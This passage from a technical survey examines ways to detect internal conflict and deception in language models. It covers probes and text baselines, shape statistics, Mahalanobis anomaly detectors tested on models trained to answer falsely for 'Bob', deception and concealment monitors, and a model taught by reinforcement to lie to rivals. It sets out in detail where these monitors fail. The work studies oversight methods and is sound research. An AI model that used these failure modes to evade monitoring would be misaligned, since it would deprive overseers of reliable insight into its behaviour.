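Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two prompts in pair $i$. The random signs remove any consistent meaning from $d$, but across four models these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published AUROC differed from chance by 0.190, while the AUROC for the random-sign directions differed by 0.203 or 0.220, depending on the prompt format.

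### Wording and topic

Another check is to train a classifier on the text of the prompts alone. The simplest kind, a bag-of-words classifier, uses how often each word occurs and ignores the order. Noël's reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the test set for evaluation awareness. The "test" prompts in that set were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so words such as "choice" and "write" were enough to separate them.

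*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with three text-only baselines. Before the model replies, the probes predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. They don't detect conflict. A prediction counts as correct only if all three parts are right, so guessing would score 12.5%.

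The main test has 920 requests. Another 220 requests contain misleading wording. For example, one states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that live inventory must be checked, but the answer is in the request. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that a separate network produces to summarise a text.

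| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94% | 60% |
| Bag of words | 83% | 39% |
| Words and character sequences | 86% | 36% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84% | 37% |

Most of the probe's 94% accuracy is no evidence about Llama, because a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, reaches 83%. The probe's accuracy also falls sharply when the wording is misleading, so it must rely partly on the same surface cues. But its lead over the bag-of-words classifier then doubles from 11 points to 22, which is good evidence that it also picks up something less superficial. Three other models gave similar results.

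Comparing a probe with a text classifier can't show whether a property is internal, though. A model computes its activations at the end of a prompt entirely from the prompt, so a good enough text classifier could match any probe on those activations. The comparison only tests whether simple features of the wording are enough to predict the property. The result can also depend on when the researcher applies the probe. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to act or abstain barely beat a text classifier before the model had reasoned about the situation, but clearly beat it afterwards. An accurate early prediction therefore doesn't mean that the model has already decided.

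Better training data can remove a shortcut once someone has found it. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained the usual evaluation-awareness probe on Llama-3.1-8B with benchmark questions and casual user requests. When another model rewrote the casual requests in the format of a benchmark, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, so that the format no longer predicted the label, and the error fell to 7.2%. However, the casual prompts labelled as tests were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and the new probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

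The phrasing of the training prompts affects the resulting direction, even when the task stays the same. Noël built directions from 36 combinations of phrasing around identical tasks. Two directions with the same phrasing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while pairs with different phrasings averaged 0.37. Among four Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones looked more aware of being tested under some phrasings and less aware under others.

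*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found a similar effect in deception probes. The choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, compared with 2.5% for the training data. The paper suggests that the probes detect particular kinds of deceptive intent, but Noël's results suggest that each probe may instead detect a particular phrasing.

Careful matching can still fail to control for topic, as it did in a 2026 test of a concealment monitor for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model gives guideline-compliant answers on subjects such as the status of Taiwan. The monitor measured how strongly the model's activations pointed to words related to a statement the model didn't make. The test compared 95 sensitive questions with matched harmless ones, such as whether Taiwan is a sovereign country and whether Iceland is. On proper nouns, the monitor reached an AUROC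 of 0.97, but questions about China unrelated to the guidelines produced 89% of the signal. Training the model to give compliant answers raised the signal to 130% of its original level, although the signal should have fallen if the model had come to believe those answers.

So the monitor tracked the topics the guidelines cover rather than concealment. The experiment was a pilot with one model and one run per condition, but the mistake is easy to repeat. Replacing Taiwan with Iceland keeps the question's grammar but changes its topic. A better control would have been an equally prominent question about Taiwan that the model answers openly.

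### What the output already reveals

A probe can pass all these tests and still be redundant, because the model's output may contain the same information. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, measured this overlap for probes that predict the loss at each token. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Two simpler numbers also help predict it: the model's confidence (the probability it gives to the most likely next token) and the norm of the activation (its overall size).

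Carmichael removed their influence with a partial correlation. This is the correlation between the probe's score and the loss after subtracting from each the part that the controls predict. With a single control $c$, it is

$$r_{s\ell \cdot c} = \frac{r_{s\ell} - r_{sc} \, r_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sc}^2)(1 - r_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

where $s$ is the probe's score and $\ell$ is the loss. Suppose the score and the loss have a correlation of 0.55, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence. The partial correlation is then (0.55 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.30. Nearly half of the original correlation was there only because both numbers follow confidence.

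The real results were similar. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the two controls reduced the correlation from 0.549 to 0.282. Across 13 models, they accounted for 57.7% of the signal on average, and for about half or more in all but one model. Adding the entropy of the output as a third control reduced the GPT-2 correlation to 0.196. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was only 0.093 after the first two controls.

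A control task wouldn't have exposed this problem, because a probe that only detects confidence looks selective: it does well on the real labels and badly on random ones. To check that the remaining signal was real, Carmichael also trained GPT-2 probes on shuffled labels, and these reached a partial correlation of only 0.014.

The 57.7% figure probably doesn't apply to conflict probes. The loss comes directly from the output probabilities, so a probe that predicts the loss must overlap with confidence. But conflict also tends to raise entropy, and a probe that predicts which instruction will prevail often uses the same activations that the model uses to compute its first word. The fair comparison in both cases is a classifier that sees only the output probabilities.

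The surviving signal may not be very useful for monitoring either. Carmichael flagged 20% of tokens with the probe and 20% with the confidence measure, then counted the errors that only the probe caught. In GPT-2, these made up 14.4% of all errors, compared with 13.0% for a random ranking. Monitoring internal activations would be most valuable for catching confidently wrong answers, but in tests on common misconceptions with three larger models, the probes were close to chance at identifying them (AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57).

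### Whether the label names the right thing

Two properties can have identical labels in the training data, in which case the training does not determine which one the probe will detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Training with rewards taught Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals every time.

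Jayabahu trained a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals, where its AUROC was 0.006. The probe may have learned the required answer instead, because the true bit and the required answer are always the same with an ally. With a rival they are always opposite, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. The low score therefore does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations.

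The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only detect a copy of the prompt. Its accuracy still shows that the information was available all along. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified conversations with allies perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. The probes differed only in the version of the system prompt in their training data. So good results on honest examples don't establish what a probe will do when the model lies. This is a serious problem for research on conflict, because a model's belief and its answer differ only in the cases that the probe is supposed to find.

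Value conflicts carry a similar risk. If the label came from the prompt, a probe could succeed by detecting which value the prompt mentions or puts first, regardless of what the model does. Che and Wu take the label from the reply instead. In the wasp nest example, one system prompt tells the model to put preventing harm first, and another tells it to put a fully useful answer first. The user's request is identical in both versions. The model replies several times to each, and the judge model, Kimi K2.6, scores each reply for both values. A reply breaks the priority rule if the value that should come second scores higher. Two replies to the same prompt can therefore have different labels, and a probe could not tell them apart by detecting which value the prompt mentions.

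The priority rule does affect the outcome, so a probe could still use it as a shortcut. In three Qwen2.5 models, a predictor given only the rule reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72. This predictor can't do better than chance when the rule is held fixed, so Che and Wu calculated the AUROC separately for each version of the rule in their main test of whether probes transfer between conflicts. They also left out pairs of values for which the rule almost determined the outcome.

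In another test with labels for the pair of values in question, the probes scored 0.79 to 0.88 at the end of the prompt. A text classifier scored only 0.68 to 0.70, no better than the rule by itself. With the full reply, the probes scored 0.87 to 0.92 and the text classifier 0.83 to 0.86. This gap is much smaller, so the probe is mainly useful before the model has written anything.

These labels have weaknesses too. When the judge rescored 1,000 replies with different instructions, 98.6% of the labels stayed the same, but this only shows that the judge is consistent. Che and Wu also dropped every reply whose two scores were less than 15 points apart. In the Qwen2.5 models, this removed about 19% of replies for the main ten pairs of values, and 54% for six pairs of protective values, such as fairness against privacy. A reply that serves both values equally might mean that the model hasn't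 resolved the conflict, so the filter may remove some of the most interesting cases.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a real signal with the right label may have no effect on the model's behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe can distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered also scored as more unanswerable along a difference-of-means direction than the ones it declined. If the model used this direction to decide when to decline, we would expect the opposite.

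The gap may be smaller than measured. The answerable questions came from existing question-answering benchmarks and the unanswerable ones didn't, so a bag-of-words classifier might separate them nearly as well. Declining an obscure but answerable question can also be right if the model doesn't have the answer.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap for a Qwen model on a safety-critical task. A probe distinguished hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model itself detected only 65 of 144 hazards, a hit rate of 45%. The paper puts the gap at 53 percentage points, apparently by subtracting the hit rate from the AUROC, although these are different measures. Still, the model missed many hazards that the probe could find.

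To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to interfere with that signal. One method, amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the information a probe relies on and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show how much the information matters for the task.

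Statistical significance doesn't reliably show that a direction affects behaviour either. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions that predict whether a model will abandon its answer. One direction scored 0.632, significantly better than chance, but removing it had no effect on the model's behaviour. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 also had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions from three models are too few to establish a general threshold.

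The more common test is steering. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a direction and steering with it is a stricter test than doing either alone, since a model can represent something that has no influence on its choices. Che and Wu's directions, which they built without labels for the pair they were steering, did well on this test in Qwen2.5-7B. Reversing the steering changed the difference between the judge's two scores by an average of 42.8 points across eight pairs of values, compared with 3.2 points for random directions.

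But steering can fail even if the model uses the information. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for probing is rarely the best one for steering, so a failed attempt with the probe's direction is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The steering method also matters. In *Interpretability without actionability*, steering with features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a few active features) corrected none of the model's errors. A different method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards, but it also undid 4 of the 65 correct detections.

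Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason, as Zeng's random vectors did when they shortened replies. This is why Sadeghi and Becker compared directions only at strengths that disturb unrelated text equally. They measured the disturbance over a set $N$ of unrelated sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \sum_{v} p_0(v \mid x) \, \log \frac{p_0(v \mid x)}{p_T(v \mid x)}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities of the next token $v$ without and with steering. $K$ is zero if steering changes nothing. Matching $K$ is better than using vectors of equal length, but a direction that barely affects unrelated sentences may still disrupt the task.

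With this control, they also steered their three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Steering made the models 18 to 44 percentage points more likely to decline when they would otherwise have given a wrong answer that varied between attempts. For confident errors, where the models consistently repeated the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Even a large effect would show only that the direction can change the model's behaviour, not that the model normally relies on it.

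### Why labelled probes are still worth using

Asking a model directly often works worse than using a probe. Choo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B four worked examples and asked it to classify the same requests as the probe. The model got 68% right and the probe got 94%. Only the probe was right in 30% of cases, and only the model's stated answer was right in 4%. The probe had the advantage of 1,600 labelled examples, but the comparison still shows that a model's statements can leave out information that is easy to find in its activations.

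Probes can also work where the text contains no evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in ten out of ten attempts, then added a hint that pushed it towards a different answer. They repeated each hinted prompt up to 16 times to collect one reply that matched the model's original answer and one that didn't, which produced between 197 and 601 questions per model. Both replies follow the same question and hint, so a probe can't separate them by the topic or wording of the prompt. The label comes from the model's own earlier answers, not from the experimenter's idea of what it should believe.

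The strongest argument for probes is that their mistakes are easier to find than those of any other reading of a model's internal state. Anyone with the labelled examples can scramble the labels, train a bag-of-words classifier on the same prompts, or add the output probabilities as a control. To test for a particular shortcut, they can collect examples in which the shortcut and the intended property disagree, as Devbunova did with formats and Jayabahu did with rivals. These checks depend on labels, so without labels for the conversations with rivals, nobody would have noticed that Jayabahu's first probe ranked almost every pair of them backwards.

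## Scores that need no labels: the shape of activations and their distance from normal

Labels for internal conflict are scarce and often doubtful, so a formula that scores activations for conflict without labels would be very useful. Researchers have tried shape statistics, which measure how unequal the numbers in a single activation are, and anomaly scores, which measure how far an activation lies from a collection of normal ones. Most results come from open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

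### Kurtosis, Hoyer and Gini

The lists (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same length. The squares add up to 4 in both, and the length is the square root of that sum, which is 2. But the numbers in the first list are all equal, while the second has everything in one number. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, define three statistics that capture this difference and that researchers have since applied to knowledge conflicts:

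$$\text{Kurtosis} = \frac{\sum_i c_i^4}{\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2}$$

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \sum_i c_i \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_i c_i} \cdot \frac{N - k + \frac{1}{2}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is how many numbers the list has, $c_i$ is the size of the $i$-th number regardless of its sign, and $c_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest. All three statistics are higher for more unequal lists. (Many textbooks multiply the kurtosis by $N$ and subtract the average from each number first.)

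For (1, 1, 1, 1), the sum is 4 and the length is 2, so the Hoyer index is (2 − 4/2)/(2 − 1) = 0. For (2, 0, 0, 0), the sum and the length are both 2, so the index is (2 − 2/2)/(2 − 1) = 1.

The Gini index weights the four numbers, from smallest to largest, by 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8. In the first list, each number is a quarter of the total and the weights add up to 2, so the index is 1 − 2 × ¼ × 2 = 0. In the second, the only nonzero number comes last and has weight 1/8, so the index is 1 − 2 × 1/8 = 0.75, the maximum for four numbers. For $N$ numbers, the maximum is 1 − 1/$N$, which is almost 1 for the 4,096 numbers in a Llama3-8B activation.

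The same change to a list can affect these statistics by very different amounts. In a list of 4,096 ones, changing one number to 20 makes the kurtosis 33 times as large, but raises the Hoyer index only from 0 to 0.04 and the Gini index from 0 to 0.005. So a large difference in kurtosis may come from a single extreme number.

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen such measures against six requirements, four of which come from research on the distribution of wealth. Only the Gini index met all six. The Hoyer index fails the requirement that repeating a list should leave its score unchanged, since (1, 0) scores 1 but (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 0.59. It is therefore a poor choice for comparing models whose activations have different lengths, though this doesn't matter when comparing prompts within one model.

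A more serious problem for neural networks is that shape statistics depend on the choice of axes. Since (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same length, we can rotate one into the other. If we rotated all of a model's activations in the same way, every shape statistic would change, even though the activations would contain the same information and a linear probe with rotated weights would work as well as before.

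### One set of activations, read with and without labels

Zhao and colleagues applied both a probe trained on labels and shape statistics to the residual stream of Llama3-8B, so their study is the best place to compare the two methods. They took their questions from NQSwap, a dataset whose contradicting documents were made by replacing the original answer with another name.

The probe for the presence of a conflict did no better than chance in the early layers. Its accuracy began to rise around the 8th layer, peaked at about 90% near the 14th, and then declined slightly. The chance accuracy in the early layers suggests that the probe didn't rely on particular words, since a probe that did would probably have succeeded there too. But it may have detected that the altered documents were implausible, rather than that they contradicted a specific memory.

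After the 14th layer, probes trained on what the attention and feed-forward parts add to the residual stream did much worse than probes trained on the stream itself. It seems that the later layers add little information about the conflict and the stream just carries forward what is already there.

For the shape statistics, Zhao and colleagues kept only the prompts with a contradicting document and grouped them by whether the model answered from the document or from memory. By all three statistics, the stream's values were significantly more unequal between the 20th and 30th layers when the model answered from the document. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern from the 17th layer, and so did both models on other datasets. The two groups differed in the stream's shape but not significantly in its length. The attention and feed-forward outputs showed no clear pattern.

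So the probe and the statistics measured different things. Every prompt in the shape comparison contained a conflict, and the statistics tracked which side won. We therefore can't learn from the comparison whether activations have a different shape when a prompt contains a conflict. A conflict alarm based on the Gini index would tend to miss the conflicts that memory wins.

The formula for the Gini index has no term for documents or memory, so the researchers did not know even the direction of the effect until they sorted the prompts by the model's answer.

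The statistics don't seem to give an early warning either. A probe trained on labels predicted the source of the answer best at the 16th layer, several layers before the shapes clearly separated. By the 20th layer the network may already be preparing the first word of its answer, so the difference in shape could reflect something about that word, such as whether it appears in the prompt. The result is also a difference between group averages, which is weak evidence of how well the Gini index would classify a single prompt.

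Zhao and colleagues thought the shape difference might predict a model's behaviour. But Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) relied on labels when they went on to control which source a model used, in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. They first confirmed that probes could detect conflicts in the middle layers of Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B. Then they sorted conflicting prompts by the source of the answer and used a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations into features. For each feature, they calculated its mutual information with the source, which measures how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about where the answer came from.

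The features with the highest mutual information formed two groups, one more active before answers from the document and one more active before answers from memory. To push the model towards answering from memory, the method subtracts the document features from the stream at the last token of the prompt, but never more of a feature than is present. It then adds the memory features up to their usual level. For Gemma2-9B it used fewer than 0.05% of the features, and the method controlled which source the model answered from about 10% more accurately than earlier ways of editing activations.

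The paper calls the method "training-free", but it still needs labels, because the choice of features depends entirely on labelled answers. In Llama3-8B, the edits were also at layers 13 to 16, where the probes trained on labels had worked best, rather than at layers 20 to 30, where the shapes differed.

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) chooses which layer to steer without requiring anyone to sort the answers. At each layer, it compares the average activation for questions alone with the average for the same questions after a contradicting passage, and it steers where the angle between the two averages is largest. But adding any passage makes the prompt longer and changes its content, so the angle could be large even if the passage agreed with the model's memory.

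### Unequal activations and difficult prompts

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, tested whether conflict changes the shape of activations. They gave Qwen2.5-3B the same questions with either a truthful or a false context and measured the activation at the last token of the last layer. With the false context, the Hoyer index was about 0.04 higher on average, and the largest 5% of the numbers' share of the total squared size was about 0.06 higher. A paired test gave p-values below 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

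With enough examples, even a small difference gives a tiny p-value, so a tiny p-value doesn't mean that the statistic is a good detector. Suppose the Hoyer index followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08 within each kind of prompt. A difference of 0.04 between the two means would then give an AUROC of only 0.64. The standard deviation is invented, but Jin and colleagues describe the effect as noisy on single examples.

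The more important problem is that activations also became more unequal in three other situations, none of which requires a conflict:

- Harder problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, the measures rose steadily across the five difficulty levels of a set of 500 maths problems, and a sample of 10,000 other maths problems showed the same trend.
- More answer options. Adding wrong options to multiple-choice questions, so that each had 15 or 20 instead of 10, increased the inequality in nearly all of 14 subjects.
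- Longer prompts. The last layers became more unequal as the background text grew from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

Jin and colleagues treat conflict as one kind of difficulty and use the statistic to estimate how hard a problem is. For example, they build a maths prompt from worked examples whose scores match that of the new problem. This raised accuracy on the 500 maths problems to 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an existing method, a difference of seven problems.

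A high Hoyer index could mean that the document contradicts the model's memory, but it could also mean that the document is long or the question is hard. Length and difficulty vary constantly in a system that retrieves documents, so they confound the search for conflicts. Comparing the index for the same question paired with two documents of similar length removes much of this variation, but it requires someone to supply the second document.

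They suggest that the pattern arises because training spreads familiar inputs over more of the available numbers. To test this, they trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial set of facts and rules. In the largest, with 1.34 billion parameters, the share of squared size in the top 5% of numbers rose from about 27.5% to 31.8% and then fell to 27.8% as training continued. At one checkpoint, this share was 29.6% for memorised facts and 30.1% for the hardest rule combinations, although the model's accuracy was 81% on the facts and 38% on the rule combinations. The smaller transformers showed no clear trend. These differences are small, so the experiment offers only modest support for the explanation.

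If the explanation is right, it could also account for the result in Llama3-8B. A model is probably more likely to keep its memorised answer if it knows the fact well, and familiar facts should also produce more even activations. The Gini index would then have been lower for answers from memory because those questions were more familiar, not because of how the model resolved the conflict. One reason for doubt is that Jin and colleagues found the effect mainly in the last layer, whereas Zhao and colleagues found theirs from the 20th of 32 layers onward. Comparing prompts about equally well-known facts would help to settle the question.

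### Scores for memory and context at each layer

Instead of using a general measure of shape, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used scores designed to show where an answer comes from. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the feed-forward part of a layer changes the model's prediction. At layer $l$, they convert the stream just before and just after the feed-forward part into probabilities for the next token, as if each were the final activation, and compare the two:

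$$P_l = \text{JSD}\big( q(x_{\text{before},\,l}),\; q(x_{\text{after},\,l}) \big)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The idea is that feed-forward layers store much of what the model has memorised, so a large change suggests that the model is using its memory.

The external context score starts from the parts of the document that receive the most attention. Its value is the cosine similarity between the average activation for those tokens and the final activation for the token the model is producing. Liu and colleagues average both scores over layers and tokens and combine them:

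$$\Psi = \text{ECS} - \lambda \cdot \text{PKS}$$

The constant $\lambda$ rescales the memory score so that both scores have the same average, and setting it requires no labels. A high $\Psi$ should mean that the model is relying on the document.

They tested this on trivia questions with three kinds of document: the original, a version in which another model had replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, and an irrelevant document from another question. Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, $\Psi$ was higher for the original than for the altered version in 79.2% of cases on average, and higher than for the irrelevant document in 84.3%.

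When asked for their confidence with each document, the models put correct and altered documents in the right order only about 20% of the time. Guessing without ties would give 50%. Much of the gap is probably due to ties, which count as failures, as when a model gives a confidence of 90 both times.

The 79.2% is a good result for a score without labels, but it isn't evidence that the score detects conflict. Without any document, the four models answered between 44% and 71% of the questions correctly. On the other questions, a correct document either contradicts what the model remembers or fills a gap in its knowledge. So the test separates true documents from false ones, which only partly matches separating documents that support the model's memory from those that contradict it. The score also only had to rank two documents for the same question. A real system often has only one, and it's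 unclear how high $\Psi$ should be for that question.

The memory score by itself didn't carry over well between tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores from all layers to predict whether an answer was correct, this time without any document. It reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77 on the trivia questions, but only 0.54 to 0.56 on a multiple-choice test. Averaging over layers, as $\Psi$ does, could also hide a conflict that affects only a few of them.

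### Mahalanobis distance

Anomaly detection starts from a trusted set of cases in which the model behaves normally and flags new cases that don't resemble them, so it doesn't require a theory of what a conflict looks like. In 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed applying this idea to a network's internal activity, under the name mechanistic anomaly detection.

The simplest method calculates the average $\mu$ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score for a new activation $x$ is its Mahalanobis distance:

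$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance is an ordinary distance with each direction rescaled by how much the trusted activations vary along it. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary independently around an average of (0, 0) with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The activations (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both an ordinary distance of 5 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 5/1 = 5 and 5/10 = 0.5. The second number would have to reach 50 to be as unusual as a 5 in the first.

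This method needs no conflict labels, but someone has to decide which cases belong in the trusted set, and that decision determines what counts as normal.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

The main test of this method uses models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight open models with 0.4 to 12 billion parameters on 12 sets of yes-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For addition, the faulty rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the rule is to check only for words such as "not" and "never".

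There is good evidence that many of Bob's wrong answers involve an internal conflict. A probe trained with labels on the last layer distinguished true from false statements almost as well with Bob in the prompt (AUROC 0.862) as with Alice (0.867). So the models still represented the correct answer when they were giving a different one.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the answer to Alice's easy questions. Their detector used the outputs of these probes, collected into one short list per prompt, instead of the activations themselves. They calculated the average and covariance of the lists for Alice's easy questions, then used each list's Mahalanobis distance from that average to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions.

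The average AUROC was 0.95 with the best types of probe, and close to 1 on most datasets where the model had learned to answer very differently for Bob. On science questions it was 0.83 or less for nearly every type of probe, including the best. The detector never saw an example of Bob's behaviour, but most of the probes needed the correct answers to Alice's easy questions as labels. Probes trained by logical consistency, which need far fewer labels, still gave AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91.

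The hard questions matter because people can usually verify only easy cases. But the AUROC in this test compares two groups of hard cases, so it would stay the same if difficulty raised every score by the same amount. In real use, someone would have to choose a threshold from the easy cases, and that threshold might then flag a large share of normal hard cases.

### What happened with more names

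The high scores may have a simpler explanation. The research group EleutherAI pointed out in an update on the project that a detector could score perfectly by checking whether the prompt contains "Alice" or "Bob". All the trusted examples contained "Alice", so any activation affected by a different name would look unusual.

EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with a set of Alice-like names and a set of Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names that did not appear in the trusted data. In Mistral 7B, the best detector that used only trusted data was the Mahalanobis distance on the activations themselves, with an average AUROC of 0.87. The best detector that also used the unlabelled test cases averaged 0.94. It looks for directions in which the test cases vary much more than the trusted cases do. It may benefit from Bob always making the same kind of mistake, because many different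 anomalies would each leave a weaker trace.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect on most of them but failed on answering science questions, judging the sentiment of reviews, and deciding whether one sentence implies another. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) then added Llama 3.1 8B, where the results were worse. With access to the test cases, the best average fell from 0.94 in Mistral to 0.79 in Llama.

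Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on three of the datasets, which explains some of the detectors' failures on that model. But it did learn to for questions about city populations, and the average AUROC over all detectors there was still only 0.49, compared with 0.91 for Mistral on the same questions. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

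Using several activation-based detectors doesn't help much, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same datasets. The local outlier factor, for example, checks whether a new activation is more isolated than its nearest trusted neighbours. Across datasets and layers, its AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. For a score that counts sparse-autoencoder features never seen in the trusted data, the correlation was 0.99. Agreement among these detectors is therefore weak confirmation.

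### Why unusual activations need not be conflicted

Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. In those cases the model's output agrees with what it knows, so the two answers can't conflict, even if the model arrives at them differently. A conflict detector should flag these cases less often than the ones where Bob is wrong. Johnston and colleagues report the AUROCs separately:

| Model and detector | Bob's rule is right | Bob's rule is wrong |
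|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B, local outlier factor | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mahalanobis distance | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, local outlier factor | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The detectors did about equally well in both cases, and three of the four were slightly better when Bob was right. They seem to have detected a Bob-like name in the prompt or the model's use of Bob's rule, whether or not this led to a conflicting answer. In Mistral, the best method with access to the test cases did somewhat better on Bob's wrong answers than on his right ones (0.96 against 0.93), but it was very accurate on both.

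Modular addition is an even clearer example. Mistral learned hardly any difference in behaviour between the two groups of names here, but the detectors still separated them well, with an average AUROC of 0.88. An alarm on this task would reflect a difference in the prompt that had almost no effect on the answer.

Difficulty can also make an activation unusual. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's 16th-layer activations for the population questions along the directions in which they varied most. The first direction separated Bob's cases from Alice's. The second separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones, perhaps because the hard questions were about smaller cities. On the science questions, an ordinary "false" would also have looked unusual, because more than 99% of the correct answers in the easy set were "true" and more than 99% in the hard set were "false". The average AUROC on these questions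 in Mistral was 0.52.

An anomaly detector can miss even a strong conflict signal because it can't isolate the relevant direction and also counts ordinary variation in all the others. Suppose normal activations follow a bell curve in each of 4,096 independent directions. Their squared Mahalanobis distance averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. If a conflict shifts the activation by five standard deviations in one direction, a labelled probe that had found that direction would have an AUROC above 0.999. But the shift adds only 25 to the squared distance on average, so the anomaly detector's AUROC would be about 0.58.

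Reducing each activation to a few relevant numbers helps in principle. With only 32 directions, the same shift would give an AUROC well above 0.9. This may partly explain why the probe outputs worked so well in the first quirky experiments. The detector based on probe outputs did significantly worse with more names, however, so EleutherAI tried other methods. The Mahalanobis distance on the full activations was nearly perfect on most datasets, so the difference between Alice and Bob must have been large in those.

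Johnston and colleagues measured the salience of this difference as the squared distance between the two group averages, divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector did very well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, except on the science questions. Mistral and Llama were deliberately trained to have their quirks. A conflict that arises in ordinary use may be much less salient, and the Mahalanobis distance could then miss it even if a labelled probe would find it easily.

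A detector can also miss conflicts that are common in its trusted set. If a system often retrieves outdated documents, a trusted set drawn from its everyday traffic will contain many clashes between a document and the model's memory. The activations from these clashes are included in the average and the covariance, so a new clash of the same kind gets a low score. Someone would have to identify these clashes to keep them out of the trusted set, which brings back the need for labels.

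## Searching for a hidden belief by logical consistency

Shape statistics and anomaly scores don't reveal what a model believes. If we could read a model's belief about a question directly, we could easily find some conflicts by comparing that belief with the model's answer. Reading it without labels would avoid two limitations of a labelled probe for truth, which can be trained only on questions whose answers people know and may learn what people think instead of what the model represents.

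Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed reading what a model represents as true from its activations. Their example was a model that learns to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each other. The model would often make false statements, but its activations might still represent the truth. They did not test their method on a lying model because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

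### Contrast pairs and normalisation

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. For each question, the experimenter writes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". CCS runs the model on both texts and takes the activation at the last token of each.

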